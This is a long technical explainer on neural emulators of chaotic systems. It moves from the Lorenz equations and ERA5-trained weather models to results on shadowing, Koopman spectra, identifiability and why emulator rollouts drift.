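# What Neural Emulators of Weather, Turbulence and Climate Reveal About Learning Chaotic Systems

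## Chaos, emulators and three tests of a learned model

A neural emulator is a neural network trained on data to reproduce the behaviour of a system, or of a physics-based simulation of that system. A physics-based model computes the next state of the air, or of a turbulent fluid, by solving equations. Most emulators contain no such equations and instead learn to predict the next state from many examples of consecutive states. Emulators have advanced furthest in weather forecasting, where several now run operationally. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that they surpass traditional models on many measures of skill and take less computing power to run.

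The atmosphere is also the standard example of a chaotic system, one with fixed rules in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. No method can predict such a system exactly for long, whether or not it uses the governing equations. So we need care in saying what a network has learned when it forecasts one well.

### The Lorenz system

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found the example that researchers still reach for. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, took a model of convection in a fluid layer warmed from below and cut it down to three equations:

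dX/dt = 10(Y − X)

dY/dt = X(28 − Z) − Y

dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

X is the strength of the overturning motion, and its sign gives the direction of turning. Y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents, and Z measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. The constant 10 is a property of the fluid, 8/3 comes from the shape of the convection cells, and 28, which Lorenz wrote as r, measures how strongly heating drives the flow. Steady convection becomes unstable once r passes 24.74, and Lorenz chose a value just beyond that.

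He started the simulation close to the state of rest and ran it for 6,000 steps of 0.01 time units, at about a second a step. For a long time the fluid turned in one direction, with slowly growing oscillations. Then, near step 1,650, it began to reverse direction at irregular intervals, sometimes after one circuit, sometimes after three or more, and it never settled into a pattern.

Two runs of a chaotic system that start almost alike stay close for a while and then separate. On average, the gap between them grows as d(t) = d₀e^(λt), where d₀ is the initial gap and λ, the largest Lyapunov exponent, is the growth rate. *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data* (2025) gives λ as 0.906 for the Lorenz system, averaged over 100,000 random starting points, each paired with a second trajectory that starts 10⁻⁸ units away.

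With λ rounded to 0.9 the arithmetic is short. An error doubles in ln 2 / 0.9, or about 0.77 time units, which is roughly how long the fluid takes to complete one circuit. Suppose a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches 1. From an initial error of 0.001, that takes ln 1000 / 0.9, or about 7.7 time units. Now improve the instruments a thousandfold, so that the error starts at 0.000001. The forecast lasts another 7.7 units, about eleven circuits more, and the next thousandfold improvement buys the same again. (The real atmosphere is probably less generous, since its limit of predictability seems to be finite however small the initial error.)

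Lorenz's paper also describes what looks like an ancestor of today's emulators. He listed the successive peaks of Z and plotted each one against the next. The points fell on a single tent-shaped curve, so each peak determines the one after it. He remarked that an investigator who knew nothing of the equations could build a forecasting scheme from such data. The scheme's accuracy would depend on how exact the plot was and how well the investigator had measured the starting values. Modern learned models are likewise limited by errors in the learned rule and in the starting values.

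### Attractors, weather and climate

Individual trajectories are erratic, but they settle into a predictable set of states. Lorenz calculated that any small volume of starting states shrinks to 0.00007 of its size in a single circuit, and trajectories that begin far away soon land on the same pair of thin, nearly merging surfaces. These surfaces form the attractor, the set of states that a system settles into and keeps visiting.

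How often the system visits each part of the attractor is a separate fact. The invariant measure is the share of time that the system spends, in the long run, in each part. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, write the version for a finite time T and a region B as

μ(B) = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ 1_B(x(s)) ds,

where 1_B equals one while the state x(s) is inside B and zero otherwise. Think of a stopwatch that runs only while the system is in B, with its reading divided by the total time. For the Lorenz system, symmetry supplies one value for free. Flip the signs of X and Y and the equations stay the same, so in the long run the fluid spends half its time turning each way. Mathematicians know that the attractor and its measure exist at all only through a computer-aided proof by Warwick Tucker, according to *Strong Fast Invertibility and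 Lyapunov Exponents for Linear Systems* (2021).

Nobody can predict which way Lorenz's fluid will be turning 100 time units from now, but over a long run it will turn each way half the time. Weather is the one trajectory the atmosphere follows, and climate is the statistics of the states it tends to visit. *The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change* (Ghil and Lucarini, 2019) treats the two as different forecasting problems with different sources of error. Errors in the starting state ruin a weather forecast, while a climate forecast is limited by flaws in the model and ignorance of outside influences such as future emissions.

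The definition has to be adjusted to fit the Earth, because outside conditions there keep changing, and the attractor itself moves as carbon dioxide rises. *A non-autonomous framework for climate change and extreme weather events increase* (2024) therefore defines climate as an invariant measure that depends on time. In effect, this measure is the spread of states today across a great many copies of the planet, all started in the distant past and run under the same history of sunlight and greenhouse gases. Climate models of any sort are hard to check largely because only one of those copies exists.

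### Where the training data come from

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the leading physics-based models. According to ECMWF, the model uses a global grid with points about 9 km apart and solves the equations of motion for everything larger than that spacing. It approximates the effects of clouds, turbulence and other small processes on temperature, moisture and wind.

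The model also needs a starting state, which observations alone cannot supply because they are patchy and contain errors. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on data assimilation describes how forecasters estimate one. They compare the latest observations with a short forecast that began from the previous estimate of the atmosphere. Software then repeatedly adjusts that forecast's starting conditions until the forecast agrees with the observations about as well as the uncertainties in both allow. The result, called the analysis, is the starting point for the next forecast.

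Repeating this for decades of old observations with one fixed system produces a reanalysis, a gridded record of past weather made by fitting a physics-based model to observations. The main one is ERA5. According to ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026), it goes back to 1940 at a resolution of about 30 km, most current AI weather models were trained on it, and its successor is expected in 2027. An emulator trained on ERA5 therefore learns indirectly from a physics-based model. Rasp and colleagues warn that it also inherits the reanalysis's biases, including those in rainfall and surface temperature.

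### Training an emulator and rolling it out

*AIFS-CRPS* (2024) describes an ECMWF emulator built and trained in the usual way. The network takes the state of the atmosphere six hours ago and the state now, and returns the state six hours ahead. Its main training data are ERA5 for 1979 to 2017, about 57,000 states at four a day. During training, software compares each output with the ERA5 state for that hour and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the difference. According to ECMWF's documentation, the physics-based model behind ERA5 advances 12 minutes at a time, so one emulator step covers the same time as thirty steps of that model.

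For a longer forecast, the emulator repeatedly takes its own output as the next input, a process called a rollout. With six-hour steps, a rollout takes 60 steps to cover fifteen days and about 14,600 to cover ten years. After the first few steps, the network works only on states it produced itself, and small flaws can compound. One cause is spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn large-scale patterns well and small-scale ones poorly. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) links this bias to the way a single step amplifies errors.

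Emulators come in three families, with some overlap. The simplest is a network that predicts the next state directly and gives one forecast, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, count 5,417 lines of code in GraphCast, against 376,578 in an American physics-based model of the atmosphere. Forecasts from such networks become blurry after several days, as uncertainty grows, because the networks are usually trained to minimize mean squared error. If a storm could be in either of two places, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two, which shows a faint storm in both.

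NeuralGCM, a hybrid model built by Kochkov and colleagues, keeps a conventional physics solver to move air around the globe and uses a neural network to estimate, for each vertical column of atmosphere, the effects of clouds, radiation and other processes the grid cannot resolve. Earlier teams had mostly trained such networks separately and then inserted them into an existing model, and the combination could drift or become unstable. NeuralGCM's solver is differentiable, meaning that software can calculate how a small change in the network alters a forecast days later. This let the team train the network and solver together, on forecasts that they gradually lengthened from six hours to five days.

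Generative models can produce many different forecasts from the same start, called an ensemble, whose spread expresses the uncertainty. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes GenCast as a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a plausible next state through a series of small corrections, given the two previous states. Fresh noise gives a different but equally plausible forecast. Google's WeatherNext 3 injects the noise into the network itself and makes 64 fifteen-day forecasts at a time.

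WeatherNext 3 trains on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how well a forecast distribution matches what happened; lower is better. For ensemble members x and x′ and an outcome y, it is the average of |x − y| minus half the average of |x − x′|. The first term alone would push every member towards the same safe guess. Subtracting the second rewards spread, so an ensemble scores best when its spread matches the real uncertainty. One version of NeuralGCM also trains this way, so NeuralGCM belongs to both the hybrid and generative families.

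### Three tests

A learned model of a chaotic system can be good in three different senses, each with its own test.

The trajectory test starts the model from a known state and measures how long it stays close to the true system. Weather forecasters measure this in days. For toy systems the unit is usually the Lyapunov time, the time in which an error grows by a factor of e. *Dynamical errors in machine learning forecasts* (2025) gives a Lyapunov time of about 1.1 time units for the Lorenz system. Even a perfect model eventually diverges from the true trajectory if its starting state is slightly off.

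The statistics test runs the model for a long time and checks whether the averages, the variability and the frequency of rare states match those of the true system, regardless of the order of events. In other words, it checks whether the model has the right invariant measure. *Learning to Emulate Chaos* (2026) makes this the explicit aim of training, in place of matching trajectories. Göring and colleagues point out that a model tuned for forecasting need not reproduce the shape of the attractor or the long-run statistics. Conversely, a model with the right long-run statistics can do badly on the trajectory test. *Data-Adaptive Learning of Dynamical Systems by Matching Transfer Operators and Invariant Measures* (2026) trains on long-run statistics because pointwise errors can grow fast even in a model whose dynamics are qualitatively right. A program that picked past days from ERA5 at random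 would get the averages almost exactly right but would be useless for forecasting.

The response test checks whether a model's statistics change as the real system's do when conditions change. Suppose a network is trained on Lorenz's fluid at r = 28, with X, Y and Z as its only inputs, and the heating is then turned down to r = 20. The real fluid ends up turning steadily in one direction. The emulator has no input for r, so it keeps reversing at irregular intervals indefinitely, even though it scores very well on the other two tests at r = 28. *Stochastic stability of the classical Lorenz flow under impulsive type forcing* (2018) connects the stability of the Lorenz flow's statistics under such disturbances to the study of human-caused climate change. According to *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026), a model has to capture a whole family of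 systems, with the varying condition as a parameter, to forecast beyond the range of conditions in its data.

### Four kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those in which people use the model. The term covers at least four situations, some harder than others.

In the mildest case, the rules and the surroundings stay the same, but the system enters a rare state. After the initial surge in Lorenz's 6,000-step run, Z peaked above 44 only twice. A network could easily be trained on a shorter stretch that contains no such peak, even though the same three equations produce it. A heatwave that breaks the local record in an unchanged climate is the same sort of event.

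A change in outside conditions is a bigger step. The laws still hold, but something that drives the system has changed, like r in the Lorenz equations or carbon dioxide in the air. *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) compares ERA5 data from 1979 to 1988 with four later periods on temperature, rainfall, water vapour and the height of a pressure level. The later the period, the stronger the evidence of a shift. The paper argues that because physical laws do not change with the climate, only the inputs shift, and the mapping from state to outcome stays the same. That is right as long as the inputs include whatever has changed. If a Lorenz emulator is not given r, the same X, Y and Z lead to a different outcome once r changes, and the network cannot distinguish this from a change in the laws.

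Measurements can change even when the world does not. NCAR, the American atmospheric research centre, notes that operational analyses jump whenever a forecasting centre upgrades its system. A reanalysis uses one model throughout. ECMWF made such an upgrade on 12 May 2026. To prepare WeatherNext 3 for it, Rasp and colleagues extended their production model's training period to the end of June and added experimental data from the new system, starting in January.

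Finally, the rules themselves can change, as if someone had rewritten one of Lorenz's equations halfway through the run. The physical laws governing the atmosphere stay fixed, but human institutions often change their rules. When a parliament rewrites the tax code or a central bank abandons a currency peg, the same state of the economy can lead to a different next state, and the records from before the change may contain no trace of the new rule.

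## What mathematics says can be learned from observed trajectories

A network can predict the next step of a chaotic system almost perfectly and still get its long-run statistics badly wrong. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) showed this on the Lorenz system in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* They trained a network on 10,000 states from a single trajectory, 0.01 time units apart, to represent the rate of change at each state. A standard numerical solver then turned those rates into a trajectory. On 8,000 further states the network's rates were off by less than 5% on average, yet some of its long trajectories followed paths that almost no true trajectory takes.

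The repair was to train on slopes as well as values. The Jacobian of a one-step rule is the matrix that says how each output responds to a small change in each input. For Lorenz's three variables it has nine entries. If F is the true step, G the network's step and w a weight, the new training loss at a state x is

‖G(x) − F(x)‖² + w‖DG(x) − DF(x)‖²,

where D marks the Jacobian. The ordinary loss has only the first term.

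Park and colleagues scored long-run behavior by the Wasserstein distance, the average state and the Lyapunov exponents. If two distributions are pictured as piles of sand, the Wasserstein distance between them is the least work, in sand moved times distance carried, needed to turn one pile into the other. Lorenz's system has three Lyapunov exponents: the growth rate of about 0.9, zero for displacements along the direction of travel, and about −14.5, the rate at which trajectories close in on the attractor.

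| Network | Training loss | Wasserstein distance | Error in Lyapunov exponents | Error in average state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | One-step error | 18.97 | 9.70 | 15.22 |
| Fully connected | With Jacobian | 0.68 | 0.012 | 0.65 |
| Residual | One-step error | 1.36 | 10.85 | 0.78 |
| Residual | With Jacobian | 0.14 | 0.011 | 0.056 |
| Fourier | One-step error | 10.54 | 22.16 | 9.43 |
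| Fourier | With Jacobian | 1.31 | 0.051 | 0.97 |

For the fully connected network, nearly all of the 9.70 error comes from a single exponent, which the network learned as −4.8 when the true value is −14.5. It got the growth rate about right (0.87). In one time unit, the real flow shrinks a displacement off the attractor by a factor of about two million, while the network's flow shrinks it by a factor of only about 120. The residual network shows that a model can get averages nearly right even when its exponents are further off than these. On the Rössler equations, another standard chaotic system, a network trained on one-step error had a largest exponent of 0.0008 instead of the true 0.0665, so it was barely chaotic.

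Many emulator developers, including NeuralGCM's team, train on several steps instead. Park and colleagues tried this on the Lorenz system, with runs of up to 50 steps. The fully connected network's Wasserstein distance fell to 1.42 and its exponent error to 4.48, both better than with one-step training but worse than with the Jacobian loss. They point out that an error made at one step reaches the next through the Jacobian, so a multi-step loss implicitly contains some information about slopes.

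### Why slopes matter: shadowing

One simple chaotic rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. If an emulator adds 0.001 too much at every step and starts from the same number as the true rule, the gap after n steps is 0.001 × (2ⁿ − 1), which is about half the interval after nine steps. If the true rule instead starts 0.001 above the emulator, doubling widens the gap to 0.002, the emulator's error brings it back to 0.001, and this repeats at every step. The emulator's run is soon useless as a forecast from its own starting point, but it almost exactly matches what the true system does from a slightly different start.

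A rule has the shadowing property if every approximation close enough to it, in both values and Jacobian, has trajectories that each stay near some true trajectory, called a shadow, for all time. Training an emulator on one-step error controls only the values, so the property does not guarantee that the emulator's trajectories have shadows.

A shadow can also be atypical. Under the doubling rule, a trajectory that starts at exactly 0 stays there, so its average is 0, whereas almost every other starting point gives an average of one half. An emulator whose shadows are atypical in this way will have the wrong statistics, however small its errors are.

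The theorem of Park and colleagues therefore rests on three assumptions. The true system must be uniformly hyperbolic, meaning that everywhere on the attractor, small displacements split into components that grow and components that shrink, at rates that stay above a fixed minimum. The network's errors in both the next state and the Jacobian must be small at every step of its own rollout, from nearly every starting point. The true trajectories that shadow the network's rollouts must also be typical of the system. Under these assumptions, the network's long-run statistics are within a small Wasserstein distance of the true ones.

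Real flows may not meet these conditions. Even the Lorenz system fails the first, because its attractor contains a state of rest, and nobody can feasibly check that condition for turbulent fluids. The second condition concerns states that the network generates itself, and Park and colleagues call it optimistic. Experiments on small systems show that a rollout can quickly leave the states the network was trained on. Shadows are probably not typical in one of the paper's examples, a one-variable map called the plucked tent map. The map's true exponent is 0.32, but one-step training gave 0.58 and the Jacobian loss gave 0.50, even though the network had learned the map and its slopes reasonably well.

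Still, the method worked on most of the systems tested, and most of those also violate the theorem's conditions. The largest was a version of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaotic patterns, with 127 variables. Training with the Jacobian recovered more than half of the first 64 exponents to within 10%, while one-step training recovered two to that accuracy.

This is harder to do at scale, because the Jacobian of a model with a million variables has a trillion entries. The team could also calculate the true Jacobian because it had the equations, whereas ERA5 contains no Jacobians. The extra term therefore adds information that the trajectories do not directly supply.

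### Koopman operators and adversarial systems

A model can also get the statistics right and the rule wrong. Park and colleagues trained a generative model on 614,400 states of the Lorenz system, and its distribution of states matched the system's well. But the model had turned a deterministic system into a slightly random one, with a contraction rate of about −11.9. Berry and Das (2024) treat this as a general problem in *Limits of Learning Dynamical Systems*. The rule, the attractor, the statistical transitions between regions and the Koopman operator are four separate targets for learning, and a good approximation of one does not guarantee a good approximation of another.

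The Koopman operator describes how measurements change, where the rule F describes how states change. If g is any quantity that one can measure on a state x, then

[Kg](x) = g(F(x)),

the value that g will have one step later. Suppose F halves x at each step. Then K turns the measurement x into x/2, and the measurement x² into x²/4. These two measurements are eigenfunctions, with eigenvalues 1/2 and 1/4, meaning that a step only multiplies them by a constant. An eigenvalue of size below one indicates decay, and its angle in the complex plane gives the frequency of an oscillation. A yearly cycle in monthly data turns by 30 degrees a step. The attraction is that K is linear even when F is not. The price is that it acts on infinitely many measurements at once.

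The usual way to learn a system's Koopman operator is to choose a finite list of measurements, estimate a matrix from data and compute the matrix's eigenvalues. In *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024) tried this method on the Duffing oscillator, a textbook system that has two resting points when friction is included. The method produced many false eigenvalues, and lengthening the list of measurements did not get rid of them.

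They then proved that for some classes of system no method can be relied on to recover the spectrum of K, which is roughly its eigenvalues together with the values that behave almost like eigenvalues. The difficulty is that the spectrum can jump when the system's rule barely changes. If a disk rotates by exactly a third of a turn at each step, every point returns to its start after three steps, and K has only three eigenvalues. If the angle is changed very slightly, so that the disk never returns exactly to its starting position, the eigenvalues spread around the whole unit circle.

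The proof uses such jumps. Suppose some algorithm converges to the right spectrum for every continuous, invertible, area-preserving rule on the disk. At any stage it has used only finitely many measurements. Colbrook and colleagues wait until its output is close to the spectrum of the current system, then stretch and bend the rule in the gaps between the measured points. This leaves every measurement so far unchanged but makes the spectrum very different, so the algorithm's output must move towards the new spectrum as more data arrive. They repeat this on a sequence of nested disks, arranged so that the modified systems converge to a limiting system that still belongs to the class. On that system the algorithm's output alternates forever between two answers, which contradicts the assumption that it converges.

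The result holds for any computer and for any distribution or amount of data. It holds even if the algorithm can also measure derivatives, so access to the Jacobian does not remove the limit. No randomized algorithm can converge with a probability above 50% on every system in the class. But the result only rules out guarantees across the whole class, and a given method may still do well on a given system. It also concerns the spectrum, which describes long-run structure, rather than the one-step rule. On the same disk, an algorithm could learn the one-step rule to any accuracy by copying the value at the nearest measured point as the measurements get denser.

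Colbrook and colleagues give an algorithm that converges to the spectrum as the data grow, and computes its own error bounds, when two conditions hold. First, the system must preserve a volume on its state space as it evolves, as frictionless systems do and many others do once they have settled down. Second, it must have a known modulus of continuity, a bound on how far apart two states can be after a step given how far apart they were before it, which limits how much the dynamics can vary between measured points. If only one condition holds, an algorithm has to take two limits in order, for instance letting the number of observations go to infinity before enlarging the list of measurements. If neither holds, it has to take three. There is no universal rule for how fast to increase these quantities together, so with a finite record a user cannot generally know whether the data suffice.

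They also tried the approach on monthly satellite maps of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021. It found 17 trustworthy eigenvalues, one of which corresponds to a slow decay over about 233 months, concentrated in the Barents and Kara Seas. In tests on 2012 to 2020, it predicted which areas would have ice more accurately than both the deep-learning model IceNet and ECMWF's seasonal model at lead times beyond one month. Training took under a second on a laptop. A volume-preserving system has no decaying modes, so shrinking ice lies outside the cleanest version of the theory. The forecasts therefore suggest that the method is useful but don't demonstrate its guarantee.

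### Two rules, one set of data

A simpler obstacle arises when the system never visits part of its state space. Consider a single variable x that follows rule A:

dx/dt = x − x³

From any start above zero, x settles at 1. From any start below zero, it settles at −1. Suppose every record that exists starts above zero, and compare rule B:

dx/dt = x − x³ when x ≥ 0, and x − 4x³ when x < 0

Above zero the two rules are the same function. They have the same trajectories, the same long-run statistics and the same Jacobian at every observed state, so any training loss computed from the records is the same for both. Rule B has no visible kink at zero, because its slope and curvature match there. But from a start of −0.2, rule A takes x to −1 and rule B takes it to −0.5. If the 4 in rule B is replaced with any positive number c, x settles at −1/√c, so the records are compatible with every possible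 resting point below zero.

Many systems have several attractors, each with its own basin, the set of starting states that lead to it. Göring and colleagues prove that if the data come from only some basins, and the model class is as flexible as a large neural network, then infinitely many models have zero error on the observed basins and an error above some fixed size elsewhere. This is true whatever the training loss.

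In a test on the Duffing oscillator with friction, three common kinds of model were each trained 50 times on four trajectories from one basin. All three reproduced that basin but failed to find the other resting point. No amount of extra data from that basin helped, but data from both basins soon did.

Training does not necessarily prefer the right model among the many that fit the data. Göring and colleagues took 20 networks that already reproduced both basins and continued training them on data from only one. The error on the other basin rose about 20-fold, while the error on the first hardly changed, so the optimizer did not stay at the correct solution without data from both basins. Initialization also favors the wrong models. Before training, all the tested networks that started with the small weights practitioners normally use had a single resting point.

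### What prior assumptions add

Choosing between rules A and B requires information beyond the data. If a researcher knows that one cubic formula covers the whole range, four exact rates from above zero are enough to fix its coefficients and rule out B. Knowing that flipping the sign of x must flip the sign of its rate of change also works, because the half the researcher has seen then determines the other half. But if nature follows rule B, the same assumption gives a confident wrong answer of −1, and no record from above zero will reveal the error.

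Göring and colleagues use SINDy, a method that builds a rule from a list of candidate terms, to show how much it helps to know the form of the equations. If the list contains the right terms, one trajectory from one basin is usually enough to recover the dynamics in the others. When they left the cubic term off the list for the Duffing oscillator, the fit was at best correct locally. They expect that nobody can write down a complete list for systems like the climate or the brain.

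Data do not always determine the rule. If all the data lie on the circle x² + y² = 1, for example, adding any multiple of x² + y² − 1 to the rule changes nothing on the data. A conserved quantity causes the same problem. A frictionless pendulum keeps its energy E, so its trajectory gives no information about terms that vanish when the energy equals E. Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025) prove in *When is a System Discoverable from Data?* that no single trajectory can identify a system with a conserved quantity, even if the modeller assumes that the rule is analytic (equal to a power series near every point). If the modeller knows the conservation law beforehand, however, it can help rule out candidates. In their example, one trajectory then identifies a simple oscillator within a suitably restricted class of rules.

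Chaos, by contrast, helps, because a chaotic trajectory visits far more of its state space than a periodic one. Shumaylov and colleagues prove that a single trajectory can identify Lorenz's system if the rule is analytic. The difference between the true rule and any other analytic rule that fits the trajectory is zero all along the trajectory, and hence on the attractor. In three dimensions, an analytic function that is not zero everywhere can be zero only on a set of dimension two or less. The Lorenz attractor has a dimension of about 2.06, so the difference must be zero everywhere and the two rules are the same. In their experiments on a larger Lorenz model, prediction outside the training region failed in settings where the model was not yet chaotic and began to work as chaos set in.

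They suggest that this helps explain why AI does well at weather forecasting. It may, but the theorem is some way from the atmosphere. Their condition asks for an attractor that nearly fills its state space, and dissipative systems with very many variables generally have attractors of much lower dimension. Clouds form when air reaches saturation, and a rule with a switch like that is not analytic. (Nor is chaos always needed. The paper has a counterexample of its own, a trajectory that simply spirals in to a point and still identifies its rule.)

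This is consistent with the theorem of Göring and colleagues, which allows any rule with a continuous first derivative. Rule B has one but is not analytic, because no single power series works on both sides of zero. But the positive result needs a perfect fit. A network with smooth activation functions is analytic and can still approximate rule B arbitrarily closely, so a tiny training error leaves both answers possible. Shumaylov and colleagues bound the effect of noise for rules built from a finite set of terms, when the system mixes fast enough. Their bound applies to the error averaged over the states that the system visits, and it shrinks as the noise falls and as the square root of the observation time grows.

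### Extending a rule to new conditions

So far the rule has stayed the same and only the starting state has changed. A change in outside conditions, such as Lorenz's heating r, alters the rule itself. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* examines networks trained on many versions of a system, with a few internal numbers that represent whatever varies between versions. These numbers often correspond to the real control parameter, but the networks usually fail outside the range they were trained on, and the paper finds structural reasons for this failure.

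In the Lorenz equations, the parameter r appears in only one of the nine entries of the Jacobian, but in an unconstrained network it influences all nine. The extra influences are too small to matter within the training range. Outside it, they grow in proportion to r until they produce transitions that the real system does not have. A penalty that pushes most of these influences to zero corrects this.

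The other problem is that changing r affects the Jacobian and the states of steady convection at different rates. The Jacobian changes in proportion to r, while the steady states are at X = ±√(8(r − 1)/3), so raising r from 10 to 20 moves them only from ±4.9 to ±7.1. A network that uses one internal number for both makes them change together. The paper gives the network two numbers, one for the weights that set growth rates and one for the terms that shift the flow.

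Each remedy worked in its test. Networks with the sparsity penalty, trained only on Lorenz systems that settle into steady convection, reproduced the chaos beyond r = 24.74, while unconstrained ones failed at the transition. Networks with the two separate numbers, trained on steady states of the Selkov oscillator, predicted that it would start to oscillate and then return to a steady state as its parameter changed further.

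These successes require the control parameter to enter the equations in a simple, essentially linear way and to affect only a few of the interactions. One test system has three variables and the other has two. Models that jump from one time step to the next, as most weather emulators do, also have an error that neither remedy removes. It grows with the square of the step length, and the paper derives a formula for how far such a model can extrapolate before the error passes a chosen tolerance. By that reckoning, a six-hour step limits how far a model can extrapolate in a changing climate. This matters for the warming experiments, where carbon dioxide goes beyond anything in the training record.

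## Experiments on small chaotic systems: why rollouts drift

Ainslie and colleagues follow an emulator's error through a rollout, one step at a time. Let u be the true state, v the emulator's state, G the true one-step rule and G̃ the learned one. The error is e = u − v, and one step later it is

G(u) − G̃(v) = [G(u) − G̃(u)] + [G̃(u) − G̃(v)]

The difference G(u) − G̃(u) is the mistake that the network makes in a single step from the true state. Call it ε. The difference G̃(u) − G̃(v) comes from giving the network a slightly wrong input. For small errors it is about Je, where J is the Jacobian of the learned step. So

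new error ≈ ε + J × old error

The usual training loss makes ε small and ignores J.

Suppose the state is a single number, ε is 0.001 at every step and J is a constant a. If a is 1.1, the error is 0.001 after one step, 0.0021 after two and 0.0033 after three. After n steps it is 0.001 × (1.1ⁿ − 1)/0.1, which is about 1.16 for n = 50. If a is 1, the errors made at each step simply add up, reaching 0.05 after 50 steps. With a at 1.1, halving ε would halve the 50-step error to 0.58, but lowering a to 1.05 would cut it to 0.21.

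With many variables, J is a matrix that amplifies error patterns whose eigenvalues are greater than 1 in magnitude and shrinks those whose eigenvalues are less than 1.

Some small errors must grow in any chaotic system, so error growth alone is not a defect in an emulator. In the true system, the growth stops once the error is as large as the difference between two random states on the attractor. An emulator can also amplify errors that push its state off the attractor. It then reaches states unlike any in its training data, where nothing constrains its output, and the values can grow without bound. The opposite failure occurs when the emulator shrinks variations that the real system sustains. If each step multiplies a variation by 0.99, less than 1% of it remains after 500 steps, and the rollout becomes blurry.

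### Twenty-nine emulators of one equation

Ainslie and colleagues tested their analysis on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (KS) equation, which researchers use to model flame fronts:

∂u/∂t = −u ∂u/∂x − ∂²u/∂x² − ∂⁴u/∂x⁴

Here u is a wavy profile along a line. Without the term u ∂u/∂x, a wave of wavenumber k (larger k means a shorter wave) would grow at the rate k² − k⁴. Long waves would therefore grow, at up to 0.25 per unit of time, and short ones would decay, at a rate of 12 for k = 2. The term u ∂u/∂x transfers energy from the long waves to the short ones, which keeps the profile bounded and makes it chaotic.

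The team simulated the equation at 1,024 points, trained each network on 150,000 states 0.001 time units apart, and then ran it for up to 100,000 steps. Some networks were fully connected and some were Fourier neural operators, which process the state as a set of waves. Two of the 29 models predicted the next state directly. The other 27 estimated the rate of change and left the step itself to a standard numerical integrator. In its simplest form, with N for the network and Δt for the time step, such a model computes

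new state = old state + Δt × N(old state)

A model that adds Δt times the output of a network N to the current state has a Jacobian equal to the identity matrix plus Δt times the Jacobian of N. With Δt = 0.001, its eigenvalues are all close to 1, so the model hardly amplifies errors from one step to the next. A network that predicts the next state directly does not have this constraint. The largest eigenvalues of the two direct models were 1.049 and 1.062. Since a unit of time contains 1,000 steps, these correspond to growth rates of 48 and 60 per unit of time, compared with at most 0.34 for the other models and roughly 0.1 for the true system. Within a few hundred steps, the direct models' states were no closer to the truth than a random state would be.

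The eigenvalue explains less of this than the paper suggests. After ten steps the direct Fourier model had an error of 0.034, about 300 times that of its simplest integrated counterpart. Amplifying errors by 1.062 per step raises the accumulated error by only about a third over those ten steps. Most of the early gap probably comes from the direct model's larger one-step error, ε. A model that starts from a copy of the current state is almost right when the step is so short, whereas a direct model has to rebuild the whole state. By step 100 amplification matters a great deal, because 1.062¹⁰⁰ is about 400.

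Among the 27 integrated models, the error after p steps was close to p times the first-step error, as the recursion predicts when J is near the identity. Ainslie and colleagues say that the largest eigenvalue also ranks these models by error growth, but their ten-step results don't support this. A fully connected model with an eigenvalue of 1.00001 had an error of 0.00039, while a Fourier model with an eigenvalue of 1.00021 had an error of 0.00001. The difference came from the one-step error, ε. They do say that long-term stability needs a small one-step error as well as near-neutral eigenvalues, and several of their fully connected models drifted over the longest runs.

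They also note that the linear law holds only for short steps and while the accumulated error is small. They computed the Jacobian at the starting state, though the values barely changed across 100 random starts. Errors can also grow temporarily even when the eigenvalues indicate decay. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, yet it turns the error (0, 1) into (10, 0.5) in one step before the error eventually decays. Ainslie and colleagues show that this effect is slight for integrated models with short steps, but no such argument applies to direct models.

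The choice of time step also makes it hard to apply the result to weather emulators, whose steps last hours. One KS model in the suite took steps of 0.1 time units and had an eigenvalue of 1.019, which corresponds to a reasonable growth rate of 0.19 per unit of time. It stayed stable throughout. An eigenvalue above 1 is therefore not a fault in itself, and a model with long steps should have one.

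### Can a nearly neutral model be chaotic?

The integrator alone does not guarantee eigenvalues near 1. The exact KS equation damps its shortest resolved waves so strongly that a simple explicit step of 0.001 would be unstable by three orders of magnitude. The learned models avoid this because their estimated rate of change is much smoother than the real one and responds only weakly to short waves. Part of their stability therefore comes from failing to learn the true response to short waves. Ainslie and colleagues recognize that the same smoothness produces spectral bias.

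Small disturbances should still grow, because the learned rate of change responds to them at about 1 per unit of time and the fastest-growing wave requires only 0.25. The two simplest integrated models had eigenvalues of 1.000175 and 1.000201, close to the 1.00025 implied by the linear part of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (KS) equation. This is decent evidence that they learned the right dynamics, since a model that had learned the wrong dynamics would also have eigenvalues near 1 but would come this close only by chance. However, several fully connected models had growth rates of only 0.01 or 0.02, well below the true system's.

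An eigenvalue at one state is a weaker test than a Lyapunov exponent, which averages growth along a trajectory. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) describes the usual way to calculate the exponent, which is to evolve a small perturbation under the linearized equations alongside the main run.

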